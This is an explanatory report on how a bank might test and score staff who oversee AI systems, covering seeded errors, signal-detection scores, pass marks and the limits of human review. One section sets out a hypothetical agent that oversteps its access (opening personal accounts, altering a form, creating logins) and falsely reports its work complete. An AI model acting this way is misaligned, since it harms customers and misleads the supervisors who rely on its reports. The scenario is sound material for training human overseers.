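The head of financial crime at Aldermoor must decide whether to buy a system that closes money-laundering alerts automatically, which the vendor is offering at a discount until Friday. She has 90 minutes, including 20 with a colleague who plays the vendor's salesman. He answers truthfully but, like the actors who play patients in medical exams, volunteers nothing inconvenient. Her materials are a slide deck that advertises 95% accuracy, a technical appendix, a draft contract, and an internal estimate that the system would save €600,000 a year.

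The appendix reports a trial on 10,000 old alerts for which the bank already knew the outcome:

| | System closes the alert | System sends it to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,300 | 300 |

The system was right on 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts, so the 95% accuracy figure is correct. But only 400 alerts were suspicious, and the system closed half of them. A system that closed every alert would be 96% accurate.

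The contract also has a hidden problem. It lets the vendor install new versions without notice and gives the bank no right to audit them. The checklist in the Financial Stability Board's June draft would expose this problem. A bank should consider how far the system's design lets the bank's staff oversee it, and what oversight the vendor provides when it releases updates. The contract should cover access, audit and information rights, business continuity, and termination.

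A strong manager asks how many suspicious alerts the system closed. She rejects automatic closing based on these results, but might allow a trial in which the system ranks alerts and analysts still review all of them. She makes any purchase conditional on advance notice of new versions and a right to audit, and she names the person who may switch the system off. Declining to buy the system would be just as acceptable if she gives the same reasons.

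A weak manager negotiates a better price, asks where the vendor stores its data, and approves the system with "a human in the loop". These steps are sensible, but that person will not see the 200 closed alerts. Another weak manager rejects the proposal because they think AI is too risky to use in financial crime work, a reason that would apply to any vendor.

In the second version of this test, the slide deck gives an accuracy of only 84%. The appendix shows that the system closed 8,000 alerts, of which 8 were suspicious, and sent the other 392 suspicious ones to analysts. This system is less accurate than the first but much better, because it misses very few suspicious alerts. A strong manager would consider approving it with conditions, including regular checks on a sample of closed alerts.

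### An agent that exceeds its remit

A scenario for a supervisor of AI agents needs a log and a working stop button. Suppose Aldermoor's agent has to collect missing documents for 40 loan applications. It is allowed to email applicants and read their application files. The supervisor works in a copy of the system with invented customers.

The agent reports that all 40 files are complete, but the log of its 200 steps contains five seeded problems. When one applicant didn't reply, the agent opened the owner's personal account and copied his income. It also told another applicant that approval was likely, searched the records of a firm that hadn't applied, changed a date on a form, and created a login for a second agent to speed up the work. The log also includes a step that looks wrong but that the agent's instructions permit. The agent opened another company's file because the two firms share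 an owner.

She should stop the agent before reading the rest of the log, since it is still sending emails. Then she has to list what it has already done and decide which applicants need a correction. A weak supervisor checks a few of the completed files, finds the documents in place and praises the agent's speed. Someone who stops the agent only because of the shared owner has also misunderstood its remit.

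Aldermoor can get realistic material for such logs from its own safety tests. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends trying to make agents act outside their limits, both before and after launch. The failures those tests produce are likely to be more convincing than any a scenario writer makes up.

### Shared libraries and leaked answers

Writing realistic scenarios is a lot of work for one bank. In the UK, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of public bodies and private firms, maintains a Dynamic Scenario Library of severe but plausible events for the whole financial sector. The 2026 edition is the first to include AI scenarios. A bank would still have to work out what one employee would see. In the library's scenario about false staff accounts, for instance, that could be a list of 60 access requests, three of which belong to people who don't exist.

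Vedanthi and Moorthy propose that each bank keep a library of records of important AI-supported decisions, which employees could use to test their judgement. These cases are realistic because they happened, but whoever prepares a test from them must remove the outcome, since anyone can find the fault in a loan once they know it defaulted. They must also restore the evidence as it was on the day of the decision, which is possible only if the bank kept it.

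A shared case is also easier to leak. If ten of Aldermoor's officers take the printing firm's test on Monday, the other ten will know by Tuesday that they should count the months. Having two versions helps, because "refuse the printer" is wrong in one of them. Varying the fault and the industry helps more. Four kinds of fault in five industries, each with a second version in which the AI is right, would give Aldermoor 40 different files from about nine ideas.

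A bank should also keep training cases separate from test cases and move a test case into training once it has become well known. It should supervise the test as it would an exam. Banks that work together could share descriptions of faults and let each member build its own files, so that a leak at one bank would do less damage to the others' tests.

### Behaviour under observation

People look harder for errors when they know they are being tested. A work sample therefore shows what an officer can find when she is trying, and she may not try as hard in her daily work. Errors are also usually more common in tests than at work, which gives her another reason to be suspicious during a test.

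A bank can easily get an indication from its own records of whether officers work differently on tests than on real files. If officers spend 25 minutes on a test file but only six on similar real ones, their test results are a poor guide to their ordinary work, and the bank should find out why they hurry before it buys more training. If the times are similar, the results are more credible, although a person can spend 25 minutes on a file without paying attention.

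Seeding reduces the problem because officers don't know which file is false. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends that institutions assess whether the people who oversee AI do so effectively, and seeding is the most direct way to find out. Staff should know that the bank does it, even if they don't know when. Secret tests would damage trust if staff discovered them, and in some countries staff representatives have a say in how employers monitor people. Knowing about the programme will make officers somewhat more alert on real files, which makes the measurement slightly less accurate but benefits the bank. Airports insert fake threats partly to keep staff alert.

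### Protecting customers when errors are seeded

Adding an image of a gun to a screener's monitor doesn't affect the passenger's bag, but adding a false sales figure to a real application could lead to a firm being refused a loan. Aldermoor should therefore never change a real customer's record. It can use invented firms, or copies of old files with new names and enough other changes that nobody can recognise the customer.

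A credit officer can find out that a firm is invented by looking it up in the company register or calling its owner, and a careful officer is more likely to do so. Airport screening tests can have a similar problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a method in which the airport prepares complete images of a bag with a threat inside and checks their quality beforehand, but this works only where screeners can't see that the real bag is a different one. Aldermoor could give the invented firm a phone number that a colleague answers, or limit seeding to faults that the officer can find within the file.

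The software also has to intercept the decision before it takes effect. An approved test loan must not pay out, and a refused one must not appear in anyone's credit record. The danger is greater with money-laundering alerts, because an analyst who does her job well may report an invented customer to the authorities. The system should tell her it was a test as soon as she decides to file the report, before she sends it.

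Someone outside the lending team should keep a register of all seeded files. Without it, these files could end up in the bank's approval statistics or in the data that trains the next credit model. If each of the twenty officers spent half an hour on one false file each month, Aldermoor would lose ten hours of work a month. The register lets the bank withdraw every open test at once if the real queue becomes too long, and it should withdraw a fraud team's tests during an attack.

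## Scoring scenarios and setting a pass mark

Suppose two reviewers at Aldermoor take a test of 40 loan files. The AI recommendation is wrong in 10 of them and right in the other 30. Reviewer A challenges 8 of the wrong recommendations and 3 of the right ones. Reviewer B challenges 9 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. If the bank counts only caught errors, B scores higher, even though she disputed more than half of the recommendations that were right.

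Counting correct decisions is fairer, since A gets 35 of 40 right and B gets only 21. But someone who accepts every recommendation gets 30 right, or 75%, enough to pass many exams.

### Discrimination and bias

A better score starts from two separate rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer challenges, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs that she challenges. Reviewer A has *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, while Reviewer B has *H* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.6.

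Signal detection theory combines these rates into separate measures of how well a person can tell wrong AI outputs from right ones and how readily she objects. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory suits any task that requires people to tell two types of stimuli apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

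In the theory, every file makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Sound files mostly cause little suspicion, though a few look odd, and faulty files cause more on average. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each type of file, both curves have the same spread, and the reviewer challenges every file that raises her suspicion above her personal threshold.

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of cases lies, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Reviewer A challenges 10% of sound files, which puts her threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound file. She challenges 80% of faulty files, so the average faulty file is 0.84 above her threshold. The two averages are therefore 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 standard deviations apart.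 This distance is her discrimination:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Her bias *c* is the distance between her threshold and the midpoint of the two averages:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A person with a positive *c* is reluctant to challenge, while one with a negative *c* challenges readily. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0, no matter how many files they dispute.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound files disputed | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
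|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 35 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 21 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 35 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

B catches more errors than A only because her threshold for flagging a file is so low. On this test, she is much worse than A at telling faulty files from sound ones.

Reviewer C has as many correct decisions as A and the same discrimination, yet she misses half the errors because she objects only when she is almost certain. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI-assisted decisions for measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI, which can hide a difference like this one. The difference also matters for training, because B has to get better at reading accounts, whereas C may only need to hear that the bank would rather she asked even when she is less certain.

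C's score needs a correction because *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) also uses, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of files of that type. C's false alarm rate becomes 1/60.

Discrimination also depends on how hard the seeded errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained seeded errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the seeded errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Aldermoor can therefore compare two officers' scores only if their files were about equally difficult.

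The same experts revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an expert whose rating was already correct had no reason to change it. Still, Aldermoor's score sheet should have separate columns for noticing a problem and acting on it, since an officer could write "sales seem high" and then wrongly approve the loan.

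Some misses aren't the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are accessible in time from whether the person can detect them. If the page that reveals the error failed to load during the test, the bank should drop that file from the reviewer's score.

### How little ten errors can prove

Reviewer A caught 8 of the 10 errors in the test (80%), but she might have done better or worse on ten others. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 49% to 94%, so she may be an excellent reviewer or one who misses about half of the errors.

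| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true hit rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 32 of 40 | 65% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Comparisons between people are uncertain too. B's hit rate could be from 60% to 98%, so the test can't show whether she or A catches more errors. Even the difference in *d′* could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). The test does show that B disputes far more of the sound files, because the interval for her false alarm rate is 42% to 75%, while A's is 3% to 26%.

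This uncertainty is serious when the result is a pass or a fail. Suppose Aldermoor wants to pass officers who catch 80% of errors in the long run and fail those who catch 60%. With ten seeded errors, it will often get this wrong:

| Seeded errors | Pass mark | 80% officer fails | 60% officer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% |
| 40 | 28 | 4% | 13% |

Lowering the pass mark from 8 to 7 means fewer good officers fail but many more weak ones pass. Only adding cases reduces both mistakes, but that makes the test longer. At 20 minutes per file, the original 40 files take over 13 hours, and a 160-file test, with 40 seeded errors and 120 sound files, would take more than 53.

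Aldermoor could reduce the amount of testing by continuing only where the result is unclear. It could pass anyone who catches 9 or 10 of the first ten errors, fail anyone who catches 5 or fewer, and give everyone else more files. An officer who catches 80% of errors would then have a 3% chance of failing at the first stage, and one who catches 60% would have a 5% chance of passing. However, nearly six in ten officers of either kind would have to return for more testing.

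The profile's 5% limit on false alarms is even harder to verify. An officer would have to judge about 60 sound files without a mistake before the bank could be 95% confident that her true rate was below 5%. A's 10% rate does not prove that she exceeds the limit either, since someone with a true rate of exactly 5% would dispute three or more of 30 sound files about 19% of the time.

### Grading the reasons

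Hits and false alarms don't show why an officer challenged a file. In the printing firm's case, she could refuse the loan because the accounts cover 15 months or because she dislikes printers. A rubric, which is a table describing what earns each number of points, lets an assessor tell the two apart:

| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Sales look wrong" | Names the wrong figure | Also names the page that contradicts it |
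| Cause | None, or a wrong one | Suspects the accounting period | States that the tool treated 15 months as 12 |
| Effect | Doesn't consider it | Says the risk is probably higher | Gets the new score of 9% |
| Action | Approves | Refuses without a new score | Refuses on the new score, or escalates with the explanation |

Every entry describes something an assessor can check against the file. A response earns no points for being "well-argued", because in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, people using AI wrote more persuasive recommendations even when they were wrong.

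Two raters should score each response separately, without knowing who wrote it, and discuss it only afterwards. Suppose they judge 40 responses as adequate or inadequate and agree on 34, or 85%. That sounds high, but if each rater calls 80% of responses adequate, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

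$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.53, an officer's result still depends quite a lot on who scores her answer. Weighted kappa suits the 0-to-2 scale because it counts a two-point difference as worse than a one-point difference.

It is better to look at the six responses the two raters disagreed about than to average their scores, because averaging would hide the disagreement. One rater may give full marks for "period looks long" while the other wants the number of months. If so, the bank should rewrite that line of the rubric and have both raters score the responses again.

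### Choosing the pass mark

Oversight needs an absolute standard, which an officer can meet regardless of how her colleagues perform. Passing only the best 15 of the 20 officers at Aldermoor would fail five people even if all 20 were excellent. *Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods from medical education, calls this a relative standard because each person's result depends on how the others performed.

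The Angoff method is a common way to set one. A panel of experts pictures someone who is only just competent and estimates how likely that person is to get each item right. Judges who find this difficult can imagine 100 such people and estimate how many would succeed, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes. The average estimates, added up over all the items, give the pass mark. With three judges and four seeded errors, it might look like this:

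| Seeded error | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance payout counted as sales | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 15-month accounts treated as annual | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Owner's loan counted as sales | 75% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Debt outside the model's known limits | 80% | 65% | 80% | 75% |

The averages add up to 3.0, so an officer has to catch three of the four to pass. The judges should discuss the 15-month accounts before adopting this pass mark. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, which sets a standard for a medical procedure, describes a rule that judges must justify differences of more than 30 percentage points until they reach a consensus.

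The Angoff method can produce pass marks quite different from the customary ones. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors applied it to two practice exams for Korea's nursing licence and arrived at pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8, compared with the traditional 60%.

A different panel might have chosen other numbers, because judges can picture very different people when they imagine someone barely competent. *Insights into the Angoff method* reports an earlier study in which discussion brought judges' estimates closer to each other but not to how candidates actually performed. Aldermoor should therefore compare the judges' estimates with results from the pilot.

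Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to the principle behind the Angoff method. They would set the pass mark by how important it is to know each item, not how difficult it is. The objection is a strong one for banks. If barely competent officers usually miss 15-month accounts, Angoff judges will estimate a low chance of catching them and the pass mark will fall, although the bank loses just as much money from a missed error when it is hard to spot.

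Aldermoor already has a standard based on importance, since the 80% hit rate in its role profile comes from how many wrong decisions the bank can tolerate. If the panel arrives at 60%, the test files may be harder than ordinary ones, or 80% may be unrealistic. The bank should find out which before it lowers the mark.

The test also needs a separate pass mark for false alarms. Judges can estimate how many of 100 barely competent officers would dispute each file that is actually sound. Combining hits and correct acceptances in one score would again reward a person who accepts everything.

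No regulator supplies these numbers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and people could defend whatever they did as the best possible option. They prefer combining simple checklists with tests of whether overseers detect errors. A bank that runs its own tests should therefore set both marks in advance, as it does the acceptable responses.

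### When errors are rare

In the 40-file test, a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, but at work the document tool makes only about 6% of recommendations wrong. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

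People can miss many rare targets even when they know how rare the targets are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes by groups of seven missed even more, because the average student missed more than half.

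*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one. The standardised effect on this threshold was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where a negative value means a higher threshold for rare targets. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed, with an effect of 0.13 that could be due to chance. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift. The researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

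This would mean that Reviewer A's *d′* stays at 2.1 while her *c* rises. If her *c* rose by 0.8, an invented figure, her hit rate would drop from 80% to about 52% and her false alarm rate from 10% to 2%. On an ordinary working day, she would look almost exactly like Reviewer C.

A test full of errors therefore overstates the share of errors a reviewer would catch in her ordinary work, and her *d′* is a better guide to that work than her hit rate. Aldermoor could make errors as rare in the test as they are on the job, but the test would then need about 167 files to include ten errors, and each officer would spend 56 hours reading them.

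It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to loan files. Most of the experiments used images or letters that people could search in seconds, whereas an officer can spend 20 minutes comparing figures. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and credit officers rarely get such feedback. On the other hand, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention, which also affects people reading accounts.

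Seeding errors in the real queue may reduce the effect as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had participants search for a letter T among Ls in displays of which one in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told participants afterwards where it was, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. But in an experiment with two kinds of target, participants improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared often in the extra displays. If Aldermoor seeds only insurance payouts, its officers may get better at finding those but not 15-month accounts.

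The mix of cases that people get feedback on can also affect how many faults they miss. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these images when half of the separate feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were. Aldermoor could try the same with a short monthly practice set, with feedback, in which half the files are faulty.

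### What live records reveal

Every bank with an AI system already has records of how staff respond to it, and the override rate is the easiest number to extract. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the override rate is

$$pH + (1 - p)F$$

A low override rate alone is not evidence of how well an officer catches the AI's errors. Suppose 6% of the AI's recommendations are wrong and two officers each override 3% of their files. The first catches half of the errors and never disputes a sound recommendation. The second picks 3% of her files at random, so she catches only about 3% of the errors. A third officer may also override 3% of her files because she receives simpler applications, where the AI is wrong only 3% of the time, and she catches every error.

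A sudden change is more informative. If a new release doubles the tool's errors and an officer's override rate stays at 3%, she probably isn't noticing the extra errors.

A very short review time can show that an officer didn't check the file properly, since 14 pages of accounts can't be read in 40 seconds, but a long one is weak evidence that she did. A log of which documents she opened, and whether she opened them before or after the recommendation, is more useful. The bank should also check whether she spends longer on complicated firms than on simple ones.

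Scoring decisions by their later outcomes is slow, and the scores depend heavily on luck. Suppose an officer approves 200 loans a year, each with a 4% risk of default. She should expect about 8 defaults, but anything from 3 to 13 would be normal, so an officer with 12 defaults may be just as good as a colleague with 5.

Blind re-review produces results sooner. Each quarter, a second lending officer receives a random sample of decided files, without the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision, and compares the extracted figures with the accounts. The sample must include files where the first officer agreed with the AI, because errors that officer missed are among them.

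False alarms are easier to find in live records than in a test. When an officer disputes a file with no errors, the new score matches the old one and the bank has a record of the officer's mistake. Each Aldermoor officer handles about 280 such files a year, far more than any test could contain. Live records don't reveal misses in the same way, so test time is better spent on seeded errors.

One seeded file per officer per month adds 240 files a year across the bank. That is enough to estimate the officers' overall hit rate to within about five percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider if hit rates vary a lot between officers. Each officer receives only twelve of these files a year, too few to rank her against her colleagues.

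### Fairness when jobs depend on the result

A third of officers who exactly meet the 80% standard would fail a test with ten seeded errors and a pass mark of 8. A bank that dismissed or demoted people for failing would punish many of them for bad luck. A first failure should lead to more test files, and then to training and supervised work. Only a pattern of failures that also shows up in other evidence, such as blind re-review, should affect someone's job.

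The test must also measure only the skills the job requires. An unnecessarily tight time limit mainly penalises slow readers and people working in a second language. An officer who uses a screen reader at work should have it in the test. Everyone should get a practice file beforehand, so nobody loses points for not knowing where the "request new score" button is.

Aldermoor should compare pass rates between groups, such as older and younger officers. Under US employment guidelines from 1978, a group's pass rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose nine of ten younger officers pass and seven of ten older ones. The ratio is 78%, just below the 80% threshold, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.58). With so few people, Aldermoor would learn more by looking for files that one group finds unusually hard and checking whether the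 difficulty is related to oversight.

Officers need a way to contest their results. An officer may have disputed a "sound" file because she found a problem that the scenario writer overlooked, in which case the bank should correct everyone's score. If sixteen of the twenty officers miss the same error, the most likely cause is poor training or a confusing screen, not individual incompetence.

A bank may want to save assessors' time by letting an AI system grade the written reasons. The EU's AI Act lists systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so the grading system would probably need competent human oversight too.

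### Checking that scores predict real oversight

All of this assumes that officers who do well on the test also catch more errors at work. Aldermoor can check this by testing its officers and withholding the scores from their managers for a year, so that nobody treats high scorers differently. During that year, people who don't know the scores measure the officers' real work through seeded files and blind re-review. If the test is valid, officers with a higher *d′* will miss fewer errors.

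The bank should also check whether the test predicts missed errors better than years of experience or a short knowledge quiz. If it doesn't, the expensive files are unnecessary.

Twenty officers are too few to show whether test scores predict real performance. If the correlation between the two turned out to be 0.4, about the same as for the best selection methods in hiring research, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.05 to 0.72, so the test could be worthless or remarkably good. If ten banks of Aldermoor's size used comparable files and pooled their results, the interval would shrink to between 0.28 and 0.51.

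## When testing pays, and when the job should be redesigned

A test is worth its cost only if the bank would act differently depending on the result. If Aldermoor intends to let all twenty officers keep deciding loans regardless of their scores, it has no reason to test them. The value of a result depends on how much money a good reviewer saves and how much a bad one wastes.

### What a review is worth

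Suppose the supplier improves the document tool, and the share of wrong recommendations falls from 6% to 2%. Call this share *p*. A reviewer catches a share *H* of the wrong recommendations, and each catch saves the bank a loss *L*. She also challenges a share *F* of the correct ones, and each of those mistakes costs *K*. Her time costs *c* per file whatever she decides. On average, one review is therefore worth

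$$pHL - (1 - p)FK - c$$

The following figures are invented. *L* is €20,000. *K* is €1,500, the profit on a sound loan that the bank turns away. *c* is €40, the cost of half an hour of an officer's time. Reviewer A, who catches 80% of errors and disputes 10% of sound files, is worth 320 − 147 − 40, or about €133 per file. Reviewer B, who catches 90% and disputes 60%, is worth 360 − 882 − 40, or −€562. An officer who never challenges anything is worth −€40.

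Reviewing 300 files a year, B costs Aldermoor about €169,000 more than having no reviewer. Testing all twenty officers on 40 files each might cost €85,000, mostly to build the files, so finding one officer like B would repay the cost within a year. If all twenty resemble A, the test would change nothing, but the bank would have better evidence than course records to show an auditor.

The same reviewers are worth less as the AI improves. Reviewer C in this table catches half of the errors and disputes only one sound file in 60:

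| AI error rate | A | B | C | Never challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +€618 | +€5 | +€436 | −€40 |
| 2% | +€133 | −€562 | +€136 | −€40 |
| 1% | −€29 | −€751 | +€35 | −€40 |
| 0.5% | −€109 | −€846 | −€15 | −€40 |

A stops being worth her time when the error rate drops below about 1.2%. C remains worth hers at lower error rates because she makes few challenges, and when errors are rare, most challenges are to files without errors. So it is partly reasonable for people to become slower to object when errors are rare.

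These results depend heavily on *K*. Aldermoor's officers can ask for a new score before they decide. A wrong challenge then takes another half hour, which costs €40, and the customer still gets the loan. With *K* at €40 and the error rate at 2%, A is worth €276 and B €296, so changing what happens after a challenge moves B from worst reviewer to best without any training.

*L* is easy to overestimate. The misread insurance payout led Aldermoor to offer the joinery firm 7.5% when its own pricing formula gives 10.5% for the true risk. On an €80,000 loan, that is a shortfall of €2,400 in the first year. If every error cost only that much, A's reviews would lose about €6 each at a 2% error rate, even with cheap challenges. But the formula treats each file separately, and one caught error may expose a fault in hundreds of other files. The law may also require a bank to provide human review, whether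 or not the review pays for itself.

### Acting on a result

A bank can grant, limit or withdraw decision rights according to what a person has shown she can do. At Aldermoor, the rules might look like this:

| Result | Decision rights |
|---|---|
| Meets both standards | Decides alone on loans up to €250,000 |
| Misses too many errors, few false alarms | Decides alone up to €150,000, and needs a second signature to approve larger loans |
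| Catches errors, too many false alarms | Follows the AI alone, and needs a second signature to override it |
| Misses most errors, even after more test files | Works under supervision until she has retrained and passed a retest |

A second signature should be required for the kind of decision the person gets wrong. If B can override the AI only when A agrees, and their mistakes are independent, the pair catch 72% of errors and wrongly dispute 6% of sound files. With *K* back at €1,500, this raises the value of each of B's files from −€562 to about €136, after paying for A's time on the disputed files. Requiring a second signature on C's approvals would reduce the value of each of her files from €136 to €112, because A would have to read nearly every file. That makes sense only for larger loans, where a missed error costs more.

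Good test results can also justify wider rights, but only for the task tested, not for a different one such as setting the limits for automatic approvals.

### When to test again

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests triggers for moving from one form of human oversight to another, such as a drop in a system's performance. It doesn't give triggers for retesting the people, so a bank has to write its own:

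| Trigger | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The document tool starts counting owners' loans as sales | A few files with the new fault |
| New use | The credit model also starts to set overdraft limits | A full test of the new task |
| Incident | Aldermoor approves six loans on the same misread figure | Everyone who handles such files, including those who weren't involved |
| Long disuse | An officer returns after a year's leave | Practice files, then a full test |
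| Warning in live records | An officer's overrides stay flat after the tool's errors double | That officer, on the new errors |

Officers don't need a retest for every new version. If the validator runs her fixed set of old files through the new version and finds the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them, the officers' knowledge is still current. If it makes a new kind of mistake, the officers need to hear about it before the test, unless the test is meant to check whether they can find unfamiliar mistakes.

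Nobody knows how long a period of disuse is too long, and the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies support different conclusions. Six months is a reasonable guess, and an annual retest would catch some of what the triggers miss.

### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

Banks may be improving the wrong safeguard, if the legal scholar Green is right. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human oversight. Green argues that all of them have two flaws.

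One problem with oversight policies is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green also sees a basic mismatch in asking people to check an algorithm's predictions when organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than those people.

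This leads to the other flaw: if everyone believes that a person will catch the errors, an organisation can adopt a system it would otherwise have to repair or reject, and blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green recommends improving an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or no longer using it.

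Green wrote about governments, but he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. It fits Aldermoor well, because the bank could use its officers' good test results to put off repairing the document tool, and then tell an officer who misses a payout that she had proved she could find it.

The first flaw Green describes is less general than it sounds. A credit officer can check whether a payment came from an insurer, whereas a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will commit a crime. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which staff at a US child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So whether people can oversee a system depends a lot on whether they can get evidence that the system lacks or has misread.

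Later work has mostly supported him on the limits of a lone reviewer. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. *Keeping an Eye on AI* addresses these limits by spreading oversight over several layers. One person checks individual outputs, others monitor the system's results over time and can redesign it, and compliance staff enforce the rules. This makes it harder to put all the blame on the reviewer. The framework leaves open what an organisation should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

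Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win approval in a public review. A bank won't submit its credit model to public review, but its board could demand the same evidence, and a scenario assessment is one way to produce it. The assessment serves Green's purpose if Aldermoor decides beforehand which result would make it stop using a tool. For example, it could commit to suspending the document tool if officers together catch fewer than 60% of seeded errors.

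Testing cannot resolve his last point, that some systems would be wrong even with perfect reviewers. A credit model that unlawfully used applicants' health records would be unacceptable even if the officers overseeing it had excellent test scores.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

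The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

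Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Showing explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

The main result may have depended on when the studies appeared. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the combined effect disappears in studies from 2022 and 2023. But the effect reappears in the latest analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each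 stage, so some errors are likely.

These results don't settle whether a bank should keep its reviewers. In the invented example, the AI alone is right 98% of the time, while Reviewer A's decisions are right about 90% of the time. An experiment that measured accuracy would show that her review makes decisions worse. Yet she is worth €133 per file, because a missed error costs thirteen times as much as a false alarm.

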